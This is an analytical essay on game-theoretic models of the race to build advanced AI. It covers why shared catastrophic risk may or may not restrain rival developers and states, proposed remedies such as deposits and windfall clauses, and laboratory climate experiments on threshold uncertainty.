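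The private gains are also very large. When Sam Altman proposed the project that became OpenAI, he suggested that the technology should belong to the world but its builders should get "startup-like compensation", according to an email reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. Quartz reported that Dario Amodei's January 2026 essay calls the trillions of dollars at stake a "trap". Some gains aren't financial. A commenter on the 2026 LessWrong post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that, for an individual, getting superintelligence soon could be the difference between dying of old age and living more or less forever. Somebody with twenty years left might accept a 10 percent risk of dying now for a good chance of living for centuries.

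The reason developers give most often, though, is that a rival would do it anyway.

### "If it's going to happen anyway"

In May 2015 Altman wrote to Elon Musk that he thought humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Musk was worried about Google's DeepMind too. "If they win, it will be really bad news", he wrote in a 2016 email quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind AI dictatorship revealed in emails from 2016*.

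According to Lawfare, Amodei later left OpenAI because he feared that it did not take the dangers seriously enough. Lawfare also quotes Anthropic describing itself as a "calculated bet". The company reasons that if powerful AI is "coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier. Musk later founded xAI as a corrective to OpenAI and Google. All these founders thought the race would continue without them, and together they added three competitors to it.

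Developers may keep racing despite a shared danger because they expect others to continue if they stop. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation has not yet arisen. Amodei makes a similar argument about countries, saying that if the democracies stopped, "authoritarian countries would simply keep going". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that being months behind "could mean being permanently left behind".

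These statements claim both that holding back would not prevent the catastrophe and that coming second would be terrible. If both are true, the size of the catastrophe does not affect the decision, however much the developers fear it.

### How the catastrophe cancels out

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, demonstrates this with a model of two rivals who are each ready to deploy a very powerful AI system. The rival who deploys first is the leader and the other is the follower. Deployment costs the leader an investment *I*. With probability π the system is aligned and produces a prize worth *V*, of which the follower gets a share *S*. Otherwise there is a catastrophe, which costs each of them *D*. Their expected payoffs are:

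- Leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- Follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)*D*, is the same in the leader's and the follower's payoffs because a misaligned system harms both equally. A developer prefers to lead when the leader's payoff is higher. Subtracting one payoff from the other removes *D*, so a developer will deploy once the prize is worth more than *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)π).

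Suppose the leader invests 1 to win a prize *V*, the chance of alignment is 0.8 and second place gets nothing. If each rival would lose 10 in a catastrophe, the leader can expect 0.8*V* − 3 and the follower −2, so leading is better whenever the prize is worth more than 1.25. At a prize of 2, the leader expects to lose 1.4 and the follower 2, so each would rather lead than let the other lead, even though leading brings an expected loss.

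Two other levels are useful for comparison. Deployment benefits the leader when the leader's payoff is above zero, and it benefits the rivals jointly when their two payoffs add up to more than zero.

| Cost of catastrophe to each rival | Prize at which a rival deploys | Prize at which deployment pays for itself | Prize at which it benefits both jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.25 | 3.75 | 6.25 |
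| 100 | 1.25 | 26.25 | 51.25 |

Making the catastrophe ten times worse doesn't change the first of these prizes but makes the others much larger. Tan calls the range between 1.25 and the break-even prize the "suicide region", and it grows from 2.5 to 25 as *D* rises. (One of Tan's propositions subtracts the two levels in the wrong order, but this doesn't affect the result.) The last column is also too lenient, because it leaves out everyone except the two racers.

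The *probability* of catastrophe still has a small effect, since a developer wins no prize with a misaligned system. If the chance of alignment fell from 0.8 to 0.5, a rival would need a prize of 2 instead of 1.25 to deploy. But with *D* at 10, deployment would do more harm than good until the prize reached 12. Tan concludes that a smaller AI disaster would not stop the race by itself, because it would mainly raise everyone's estimate of *D*.

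In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, both sides survive if neither strikes, so waiting is worth zero instead of −(1 − π)*D*. With the same numbers, a first strike would need a prize of 3.75 when *D* is 10 and 26.25 when it is 100, so a worse war is a stronger deterrent. The commentator Hunter Ash, whom *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes and disagrees with, similarly says that a country can own nuclear weapons without using them, but that making advanced AI is the same action as "firing" it.

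### Thinking oneself the safer developer

So far, both rivals have had the same chance of building an aligned system. Suppose instead that a developer believes its own chance is 0.8 and its rival's is only 0.75. By deploying first, it expects to replace a 25 percent risk of catastrophe with a 20 percent one. When *D* is 10, this lowers its expected loss by 0.5, and the prize needed to justify deployment drops from 1.25 to 0.625. If it believes its rival's chance is only 0.7, deployment is justified even with no prize.

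When *D* is 100, five percentage points are worth 5, which is five times the whole investment. The required prize is then −5, so the developer would deploy to keep its rival from going first, even if success had negative value for it. Tan calls this extra motive the "saviour premium". Because of it, the developers who fear catastrophe most may be the most eager to hurry. Both rivals can have this motive, although they can't both be the safer one. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

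The effect also works in reverse. If a developer thought its rival was slightly safer, at 0.85 against its own 0.8, it would wait for a prize of 7.5 when *D* is 100, so shared danger would restrain it quite well. But people who start AI companies because they distrust the existing ones are unlikely to think their rivals are safer.

Musk feared that DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship", which could happen even if the AI did exactly as it was told. In the model, this fear makes a developer's payoff from living under a rival's aligned AI negative. If that payoff is −1, the developer would deploy for a prize of only 0.25.

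### Would the rival really go ahead regardless?

The cancellation depends on the follower facing the whole risk of catastrophe. In Tan's model, the follower does, because if one developer waits, the other deploys at once with the same chance of failure, so the two never both wait.

We can relax this assumption by supposing that, if a developer holds back, there is some chance that its rival also holds back and nothing happens. Waiting now avoids part of the danger, so *D* no longer cancels. With the same investment and alignment chance, and nothing for second place, the prize at which a developer deploys becomes:

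| Chance that the rival also holds back | Prize needed when *D* is 10 | Prize needed when *D* is 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 10% | 1.5 | 3.75 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 13.75 |
| 100% | 3.75 | 26.25 |

When *D* is 100, a 10 percent chance that the rival would hold back triples the prize needed to make racing worthwhile. The worse the catastrophe, the more certain a developer must be that its rival won't hold back before it can ignore the danger. Tan's result is therefore weakest for the enormous catastrophes it was meant to describe.

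Delay would also help. In Tan's model, the chance of alignment rises with the time spent on safety research, quickly at first and then more slowly. Ten percent more time would raise it from 0.8 to about 0.83. If holding back let a rival take that extra time before deploying, the prize needed to justify racing would be about 5 when *D* is 100, even though the rival was certain to deploy eventually.

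Whether rivals would race regardless is partly a question of fact. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) take no position on whether to race against an opponent who is certain to race no matter what, because they think no such opponent exists. They argue that a country that races persuades its opponents that they must race too, so believing that rivals will race can lead them to do so. In July 2025 they didn't think a real race had begun, because governments were investing little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models were free to download. By contrast, Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that opposes a pause, cites the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, who announced a plan to reach superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

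AI companies clearly watch each other. Anthropic won't promise to pause alone, but it commits to delaying highly capable models if it has a clear lead and can't yet make a strong case that they are safe. It also commits to matching its competitors' precautions if all of them have strong ones. When Anthropic adopted this approach in February 2026, the research organisation GovAI predicted in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it would affect what other companies did next, and worried that some would use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. GovAI would have no reason to worry if other companies were going to do the same thing whatever Anthropic did. OpenAI paused some of its frontier work after the Hugging Face incident, which is another sign that developers don't always continue despite the risks.

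Tan answers that the model describes the end of a race already under way, when the rival will accelerate by default. That is a fair restriction, and "the rival will deploy" is more plausible about a company with a finished system than about one with a ten-year plan. But the result then applies only to the last few moves of a race, whereas people use "someone else will" to justify joining one. Shared danger can make restraint worthwhile in models where rivals respond to each other, including those by Roussel and colleagues, by Katzke and Futerman (2025), and by Root (2026) in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*.

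The other claim, that second place is worth nothing, is also doubtful. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that very advanced AI might let its owner dominate countries with today's AI, but argue that it would not necessarily do so against countries only one step behind. A trailing country could also steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centres. And if the leader lost control of its own system, it would not dominate anyone. If second place were worth 20 percent of the prize, a rival would deploy at 2.08 instead of 1.25, and at 30 percent it would wait for 3.13. With *D* at 10, both figures are still below the point where the benefits of deployment outweigh its risks, so a second place worth this much would reduce the problem without removing it.

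### Changing the payoffs

If voluntary restraint fails because *D* cancels, a regulator could add a cost that only the leader pays. Tan proposes that developers deposit money with an independent custodian before they deploy, and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. A fine due only after an existential catastrophe would be useless because nobody would be left to collect it.

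In Tan's equations, the deposit has to be twice *D* to move deployment to the jointly beneficial point. When *D* is 10, a deposit of 20 raises the required prize from 1.25 to 6.25. In these equations, the developer loses the deposit only if the system turns out to be misaligned, whereas under the written proposal it loses the deposit for any uncertified deployment. A deposit of 4 would then be enough, because the developer would be certain to lose it instead of having a 20 percent chance of losing it. The difference matters in practice because Tan admits that no company or country could post twice the cost of global ruin.

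Smaller deposits would still discourage some deployments, and Tan thinks they would work best against disasters that people survive. The certificate is a harder problem, because it requires an inspector who can tell whether a very capable system is aligned, and nobody can reliably do that yet. Even with a perfect inspector, a developer that expected to dominate the world might accept losing the deposit.

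Tan's other remedy is to share the prize, for example through a "windfall clause", an agreement to distribute very large AI profits. When *D* is 10, giving second place 40 percent of the prize would move deployment to a prize of 6.25, where both developers would break even and neither would have a reason to get there first. When *D* is 100, the share has to be almost 49 percent. At 50 percent nobody would hurry, because the leader would pay for the investment and receive no more than the follower.

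Sharing addresses the fear of losing directly, which a deposit does not. But the follower has to believe that the winner will pay. Tan assumes that second place is worth almost nothing because the winner could dominate the loser in every domain. A winner that powerful could also refuse to hand over 40 percent. The agreement would therefore be most credible between rivals who expected to remain roughly equal, but they also have the least need for it.

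### Cutting corners to stay ahead

Tan's rivals decide only when to deploy, whereas the earlier *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models rivals who decide how careful to be. Each team has a random level of capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Safety slows a team down, so the team whose capability minus safety is highest builds the first AI. If the winning team's safety level is 0.7, for example, there is a 70 percent chance that the project succeeds and a 30 percent chance of disaster.

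Winning is worth 1 to a team and a disaster is worth 0. The value of a rival's success depends on the teams' hostility toward each other, which the paper calls enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

A team that cuts its safety precautions slightly is a little more likely to finish first, but a disaster is more likely if it does. The more rivals a team has, the less likely it is to win and face the consequences of its own carelessness, so it cuts precautions further. The table applies the paper's formulas to a case in which dropping every precaution makes up for half of the largest possible gap in capability.

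| What the teams know | Disaster risk: 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 45% |

More teams and more hostility both make disaster more likely here, which weakens the case for joining a race to make it safer. Knowledge can also increase the danger. Teams that know nothing about where they stand all choose the same moderate precautions, but a team that knows it is weak will gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind will take fewer precautions to stay ahead. Tan similarly concludes that monitoring reassures a developer while its rival is far behind, but could set off a sprint when the rival is about to deploy.

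Armstrong and colleagues never let a disaster be worse than losing to a hated rival, which is a strange assumption if the disaster is human extinction. If a disaster is instead as much worse than losing as winning is better, the risk in the case with five hostile teams that know nothing falls from 60 to 20 percent. The harm from a disaster still cancels out when a team compares winning with letting an equally careless rival win, as in Tan's model. But it doesn't cancel out when the team chooses how careful to be, because if the team wins, its own carelessness adds to the risk. So even a developer that is sure someone will build the system has a selfish reason to build its own carefully.

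### When everyone means well

A developer may take a dangerous step even if no developer is selfish or hostile. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group whose members all want what is best for everyone, where any one of them can take a certain action alone. Each member honestly estimates whether the action would do good. If the action is harmful, it still goes ahead if just one member is optimistic enough to judge it beneficial.

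If five developers each have an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly judging a step safe, the chance that all five judge it correctly is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59 percent. The chance that at least one proceeds is therefore 41 percent. With ten developers it would be 65 percent. To bring the risk for five developers down to 10 percent, each would have to reduce its error rate to about 2 percent.

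This calculation assumes that the developers make their mistakes independently, but they read the same research and run many of the same tests, so if one is wrong the others probably are too. If they always made the same mistakes, the chance would be only 10 percent, and the real figure is presumably in between. But the developers also differ in temperament and in how much they stand to gain, and the decision falls to whichever is most willing to go ahead.

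Bostrom and colleagues recommend that anyone in this position become more reluctant to act alone. If a developer thinks a step is safe but four others with similar evidence have declined to take it, the developer should ask how likely it is that all four are wrong. A forum post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, defends acting alone. That is probably right for many inventions, because society can keep the good ones and abandon the bad ones, but nobody could reverse a step that had already caused a permanent loss of control.

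The physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that uranium might make an extraordinarily powerful bomb. According to Bostrom and colleagues, he at first resolved to tell no one. When war broke out, he decided that the Germans were probably working on such a bomb and confided in his colleagues, which set off the British atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

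## When can shared danger lead rivals to slow down?

Rotblat could not see how far the Germans had got with their bomb, and he overestimated their progress. Rivals who can watch each other and adjust their speed may find it easier to hold back. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked when two firms that care only about profit would slow down voluntarily. They found that the firms can restrain each other if the danger is large enough, but race if it is small.

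### Two firms and a rising safety level

Each firm in the model chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. Meanwhile, alignment research and other preparations raise the safety level, which is the highest capability that is safe. This level is the model's danger threshold. It rises at a fixed speed, *g*, which is slower than a racing firm's speed, and both firms always know where it is. There is no risk while both firms are at or below it. Once the leader is above it, a disaster could happen at any moment and would permanently end both firms' profits.

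A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β. Future profits lose value to the firm at the discount rate, *r*. Because the risk may rise as the leader gets further above the safety level, Fudenberg and Koh summarise it as an "effective hazard", the constant hazard rate that would make racing worth as much as it is under the actual pattern of risk.

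If both firms race, their profits grow at a rate of α − β. If both pace, staying exactly at the safety level, profits grow at only *g* times that rate, but there is no risk. Slowing down together therefore lowers each firm's profit growth by (1 − *g*)(α − β). A firm that slows down alone loses more, (1 − *g*)α, because its rival keeps cutting into its profits as fast as before.

These two amounts are the cutoffs that determine how the firms behave. If the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, racing is an equilibrium (neither firm could do better by changing its plan alone) and permanent pacing is not. Between the cutoffs, both are equilibria. Above the upper cutoff, pacing is still an equilibrium, but always racing is not, because a firm in the lead would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did.

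Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which α is 2, β is 1, *r* is 3 and *g* is 0.5, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0. Pacing is worth 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)), and racing is worth 1/(*r* − α + β + hazard). Both values are multiples of what a firm would earn in one unit of time at its starting profit rate. The effective hazard in their example is 0.9, and the table also includes a lower and a higher hazard.

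| Effective hazard | Value of pacing together | Value of racing | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.400 | 0.435 | Racing |
| 0.9 | 0.400 | 0.345 | Racing or pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.400 | 0.313 | Pacing |

At a hazard of 0.9, both firms would be 16 percent better off if both paced, but neither can bring this about by itself. Suppose a firm with a small lead slows down until its rival catches up. If the rival then paces too, the first firm benefits from having slowed down. If the rival keeps racing, the first firm ends up with 0.340, slightly less than the 0.345 it would have had from racing from the start, because it gave up its lead for a brief period of safety. One pair of firms could therefore pace while another pair in the same position races, depending on what each firm expects its rival to do.

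Faster safety research helps because firms give up less by slowing down. If *g* rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs would fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and firms facing a constant hazard of 0.3 could sustain pacing. But if the risk grows in proportion to the leader's distance above the safety level, racing can remain an equilibrium however fast safety advances, because a racing firm gets only slightly ahead of the safety level and so adds little risk.

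### Why a low risk leads to racing

Low risk rules out permanent pacing because a firm can always race instead. If it starts level with its rival and always races, the rival can never overtake it. Whatever the rival does, the firm faces the same risk as in a mutual race and earns at least as much. At a hazard of 0.3, racing earns it at least 0.435, so it has no reason to accept the 0.400 from permanent pacing.

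Both firms prefer the race, so they don't see this as a failure to cooperate. But because they never stop, the disaster eventually happens. At a constant hazard of 0.3 per unit of time, the chance of disaster is 26 percent after one unit and 95 percent after ten.

Fudenberg and Koh also prove a stronger result. When risk is low, firms that discount the future heavily enough always race, even if they can make threats and promises that depend on everything that has happened so far. The example's discount rate of 3 is too low for this proof to apply. Permanent pacing is still impossible in the example, but some partial restraint might be possible.

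A risk too low to make rivals slow down can still be high by ordinary standards. Suppose profits grew by 40 percent a year if firms raced and by 20 percent if they paced together. The firms could sustain pacing only if racing carried a hazard of at least 0.2 a year, or roughly an 18 percent chance of disaster in the first year. The lower end of Evan Hubinger's estimate, a 10 percent chance of catastrophe within a decade, comes to about 1 percent a year. At that risk, firms interested only in profit would not pace if doing so lowered annual profit growth by more than about one percentage point.

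However, these firms count only their lost profits, not anyone's death. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms cared about any of the wider harm. We can extend their example to include this harm. At a hazard of 0.3, both firms would prefer pacing if the disaster meant a further loss of 0.38 on top of their lost profits. That is slightly less than the whole value of pacing, so an executive who cared about staying alive as much as about the company's future profits would prefer to pace. But at a hazard of 0.01, the further loss would have to be about 29, more than 70 times the value of pacing, so fear for one's own life is a much weaker restraint when the risk is small.

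### How quickly rivals need to find out

Fudenberg and Koh represent companies' internal use of unreleased models as a fixed delay, *L*, before a firm's progress reaches the market and its rival can see it. During the delay, a firm that has agreed to pace itself can race in secret. Its rival starts racing when the delay ends, but the first firm keeps the advantage it gained.

With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the other numbers as before, the value of cheating in this way is about 0.417 − 0.072*e*^(−2.4*L*), where *L* is the delay before the rival notices. Cheating is worth 0.345 if the rival notices at once, 0.395 after a delay of 0.5, and 0.410 after a delay of 1. Pacing is worth 0.400, so it lasts only if the rival notices hidden progress within about 0.61 units of time. At a hazard of 0.6, the limit falls to 0.09. At hazards above the upper cutoff, pacing can last with any delay, although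 mutual racing also remains possible.

The length of a unit of time in the model depends on how heavily the firms discount future profits. If they discounted them at 30 percent a year, for example, a unit would be ten years. At a hazard of 0.9, the firms would then have about six years to discover cheating, but at 0.6 they would have less than a year.

Outside evaluators who work inside a company could shorten the delay, and Fudenberg and Koh suggest METR as an example. But in their argument, this works only if the rival learns what the evaluators find. Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment, for example, left other companies with less information to respond to.

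The earlier paper *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies firms whose only decision is when to stop for good. Once the risk is high enough, each firm wants to stop if the other will. If each can see immediately when the other stops, both stop by the point where a firm would no longer want to pull ahead of a rival that had stopped level with it. That point can come very late. In one example, the hazard rate starts at 0.2 and doubles about every 1.7 units of time. A firm whose rival never got started would stop after 1.9 units, with a 44 percent chance of disaster by then. Two active rivals might continue for as long as 3.5 units, which would raise that chance to 78 percent.

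Slow detection can keep the firms racing forever. A firm that stops first loses ground and remains exposed to the danger until its rival notices, so it may prefer not to stop at all. Distrust has a similar effect. In a version of the model where each firm suspects that its rival may be a fanatic who will never stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster if trust is too low. With moderate trust, the firms might either stop immediately or race forever. Somewhat faster detection can then make matters worse, because each firm loses little by waiting for proof that the other has stopped, and neither stops if both wait.

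### When a moratorium serves a state's own interest

Roussel and colleagues apply similar reasoning to two states that must each decide whether to race toward superintelligence or pause. Their model has four variables:

- The capability gap between the leader and the laggard.
- The winner's advantage, from 0 (the loser does just as well) to 1 (the winner takes everything).
- The cost of losing control, compared with a safe win, which is worth 1.
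- Technological uncertainty, which determines how much luck affects who wins.

In Roussel and colleagues' model, racing improves a state's chance of winning, but if a racing state wins, there is a 15 percent chance that its system causes a catastrophe. They base this figure on surveys of AI researchers, but it is a rough guess because the surveys cover AI in general and not the extra danger of racing. A state that pauses can still win, and with no risk. The "pause" is therefore closer to very careful development than to a permanent ban, which makes it look more attractive.

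The table gives the expected payoffs for two equally capable states when the winner takes everything, technological uncertainty is 0.1 and the penalty for losing control is 5.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This state pauses | 0.50 | −0.43 |
| This state races | 0.08 | −0.33 |

Each state does best by pausing if its rival pauses and racing if its rival races, a situation Roussel and colleagues call "Trust". If the harm from losing control is below about 1.6, the states are in "Preemption", where both race. If it is above about 8.9, they are in "Safe Harmony", where each would pause even if the other raced.

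The fourth situation, "Subversion", arises between unequal states. A leader that will probably win anyway has little reason to take risks, but the laggard may see racing as its only chance. For example, suppose the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both behaved alike. The leader then pauses and the laggard races when the harm from losing control is between about 1.4 and 3.6. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental support for this pattern. Participants responded to their opponents' earlier choices, and those who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development.

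These figures are easier to judge as gambles. A state that puts the harm of ruin at 1.6 would accept up to a 39 percent chance of ruin, with victory otherwise, to avoid certain defeat. At 8.9, it would accept only about a 10 percent chance. For evenly matched states, a moratorium is therefore in a state's own interest if the state would refuse the 39 percent gamble and trusts its rival to pause. If the state would refuse even the 10 percent gamble, a moratorium is in its interest whether or not it trusts its rival. Many governments would probably refuse the 39 percent gamble if they believed the danger was real.

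Pausing also becomes easier when there is less to gain from winning. If the winner's advantage fell from 1 to 0.7, the two costs would drop from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling the technological uncertainty instead would lower them to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners would do less to help a developer win.

Roussel and colleagues argue that states increasingly see loss of control as costly. They point to opinion polls and to the declaration that 28 countries signed at the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. This is evidence of concern, but we can't infer from it how much risk a government would accept to avoid losing to a rival.

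### A prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is so dangerous that it is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if the other does, and races only if it expects the other to race. People often describe the AI race instead as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint. Demis Hassabis expressed the trust-dilemma preference in January 2026. Fudenberg and Koh report that when an interviewer asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, he answered "I think so".

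Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, calculate when a race between countries stops being a prisoner's dilemma and mutual restraint becomes stable. Suppose finishing first is worth 10 to a country and finishing second is worth 2. Two countries that behave alike each have a 50 percent chance of finishing first, but a country that accelerates while its rival holds back has a 75 percent chance. The expected gain from accelerating is therefore 0.25 × 8, or 2. If the shared harm from accelerated development is less than 2, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is more than 2, mutual restraint is stable, but so is mutual acceleration.

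Abraham and colleagues also consider a race that lasts for many rounds. If AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, and countries benefit more in the meantime when both are cautious than when both accelerate, each can deter the other from accelerating by threatening to accelerate permanently in response. This works only if they can detect cheating.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma by revising the values of two outcomes. They begin with 4 for racing while the rival holds back and 3 for mutual restraint. They lower the first to 3 because they doubt that a country could dominate a rival only slightly behind it, and raise the second to 5 because cooperation could reduce the risks further and bring other benefits. The numbers only rank the outcomes by preference. Anyone who thinks that even a small lead would be decisive could value the first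 outcome at more than 5, which would restore the prisoner's dilemma.

### Why the models disagree

In Tan's model, the harm from a catastrophe cancels out of the decision, while in these models greater harm can lead rivals to hold back. The model by Abraham and colleagues produces both results. A country whose rival accelerates faces the shared danger whatever it does, so the danger doesn't affect its decision. But if the rival holds back, the country's own choice determines whether there is any danger, and the size of the catastrophe matters a great deal. Tan studies the end of a race, when the rival will go ahead, whereas Abraham and colleagues study the choice before the race begins.

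Whether a developer can expect its rival to hold back depends partly on whether they can observe each other's choices. The countries in the single-round model choose at the same moment, so they have to trust each other from the start, while the firms in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* can watch each other. A firm that slows down may persuade its rival to do the same, and a firm that cheats can expect its rival to race.

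Whether a decision is final also matters. A firm that races this month can slow down next month, which gives its rival time to respond. In Tan's model, the first deployment ends the game, so nobody can later reward restraint or punish a broken promise. The firms in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* never reach such a point, because their profits grow gradually and neither can win outright. That paper's model is therefore less reassuring if a single system might let one firm win. Pacing would be hardest to sustain just before a firm completed such a system, and a rival that expected this might start racing earlier.

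Finally, a worse catastrophe encourages restraint only if restraint makes the catastrophe less likely, which it never does in Tan's basic model. It does in the model by Roussel and colleagues, where a state that pauses while an equal rival races still has an 18 percent chance of winning with a safe system. Pausing therefore lowers the overall risk of catastrophe from 15 to about 12 percent. Because this reduction is small and pausing makes defeat more likely, a state pauses alone only if catastrophe is far worse than defeat, with a cost above 8.9 in the model.

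AI companies are now closer to the situation in the gradual models, since they release new systems every few months, watch their competitors closely and can still slow down after speeding up. A company about to finish a system it expected to be decisive would be much closer to the situation in Tan's model, and its rivals might not know this. Companies and governments that want to rely on mutual restraint therefore have good reason to arrange it well before anyone reaches that stage.

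## What does an uncertain threshold do to cooperation?

The firms in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* can stay just within the limit of safety because they always know where it is. Real developers don't know where the limit is. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from laboratory games about climate change, in which groups of people pay to avoid a tipping point, a level of warming beyond which the climate would change abruptly and disastrously.

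### How a threshold changes the game

Economists usually describe climate negotiations as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by not contributing, whatever the others do. In a coordination game, such as the trust dilemma, each player wants to contribute if enough others do.

The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg argue that a known tipping point turns the first game into the second. If the other countries have cut their emissions almost enough, the last country decides whether the catastrophe happens, so it has a strong reason to cut its own. If nobody knows where the tipping point is, the last country's cut only makes the catastrophe a little less likely. That may not be worth the cost, in which case the countries are back in the prisoner's dilemma.

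Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested how much uncertainty this takes, using results from 500 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany who played in groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to 20 poker chips to a joint project. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the other ten cost €1 each. Each contributed chip paid €0.05 to every member of the group. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, every member lost €15. Before deciding how much to contribute, the players proposed a group target and pledged individual contributions, but neither was binding.

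In one version, the threshold was exactly 150 chips. If all ten players gave 15 chips, each would finish €12.50 ahead, and if nobody gave any, each would lose €4. In the other four versions, the threshold could be any number in a range centred on 150, and a computerised spinning wheel set it only after everyone had contributed.

Suppose the other nine players have done their part, and the tenth is deciding whether to buy one last €1 chip. The chip returns €0.05 to its buyer, so its net cost is €0.95. If the range is 10 chips wide, the chip lowers the chance of losing €15 by 10 percentage points, which is worth €1.50, so the player should buy it. If the range is 20 chips wide, the chip is worth only €0.75, and the player should keep the money. The break-even range is 15/(1 − 0.05), or about 15.8 chips, which Barrett and Dannenberg call the dividing line.

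Beyond that line, contributing still benefits the group. Even when the range is 100 chips wide, a €1 chip saves the ten players €1.50 in expected losses and pays them another €0.50. But the player who buys it gets only a tenth of that total, or €0.20.

| Threshold | Value of the last chip to its buyer, in reduced risk | Average group total | Success in avoiding the loss | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
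|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.00 | 151 | 8 of 10 groups | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 154 | 4 groups certain, 6 with a 30–80% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | 117 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | 113 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | 77 | 1 group with a 7% chance | 18% |

Cooperation collapsed between the second and third versions, although the number of chips that guaranteed a group's safety rose only from 155 to 160. If each player had given 16 chips in the third version, they would have finished €12 ahead, only 50 cents less than in the easiest version. But the most generous group gave 139 chips, one short of the lowest possible threshold.

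The average pledge rose slightly, from 14.7 chips when the threshold was certain to 15.8 when its range was widest, while the average contribution fell from 15.1 chips to 7.7. In a questionnaire afterwards, players with the narrow ranges mostly said they had pledged what they intended to give. Those with the wider ranges said they had pledged mainly to encourage others.

Each version had only ten groups, but the difference between the two sides of the dividing line is far too large to put down to chance. The results for the exact threshold and the widest range came from the pair's earlier experiment, *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), which also found that uncertainty about the *size* of the loss did little harm. The same arithmetic explains why, since a loss equally likely to be €10 or €20 still averages €15, and a player who cared about average winnings would make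 the same choice as before.

If the catastrophe causes a larger average loss, though, players can cooperate under more uncertainty about the threshold. If they stood to lose €95 instead of €15, the dividing line would move out to 100 chips, and even the widest range would leave them in a coordination game. The 2014 experiment didn't test this, but it follows from the same formula.

### How precise would a warning have to be?

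Scientists might be able to restore cooperation by narrowing the range of possible thresholds as the threshold approaches. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals, and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested this on 240 people at the University of Western Australia. They played ten rounds in groups of six. Each player started with $40 and could pay $0, $2 or $4 per round into a common fund. If the fund ended below the threshold, everyone lost 90 percent of their remaining money.

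Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, while the others knew only that it was between $0 and $240. After five rounds, some of the uncertain groups received a surprise warning that narrowed the range.

| What the group knew about the threshold | Average fund | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly $120 | $119 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 42% |
| Narrowed to $84–$156 | $109 | 38% |
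| Narrowed to $108–$132 | $124 | 61% |

The less precise warning made no significant difference, while the more precise one raised contributions to about the level of the groups that knew the threshold from the start. But with ten groups in each condition, the increase in the chance of success from 42 to 61 percent could be luck.

Even after the precise warning, most groups aimed for the middle of the range. With $120 in the fund, players who had each paid $20 had an even chance of keeping either their remaining $20 or only $2 of it, an average of $11. If each had paid $2 more, the fund would have reached $132 and everyone would have been certain to keep $18. Only two groups in ten did this. An AI developer told that a danger lies between two levels of capability might also treat the midpoint as the limit.

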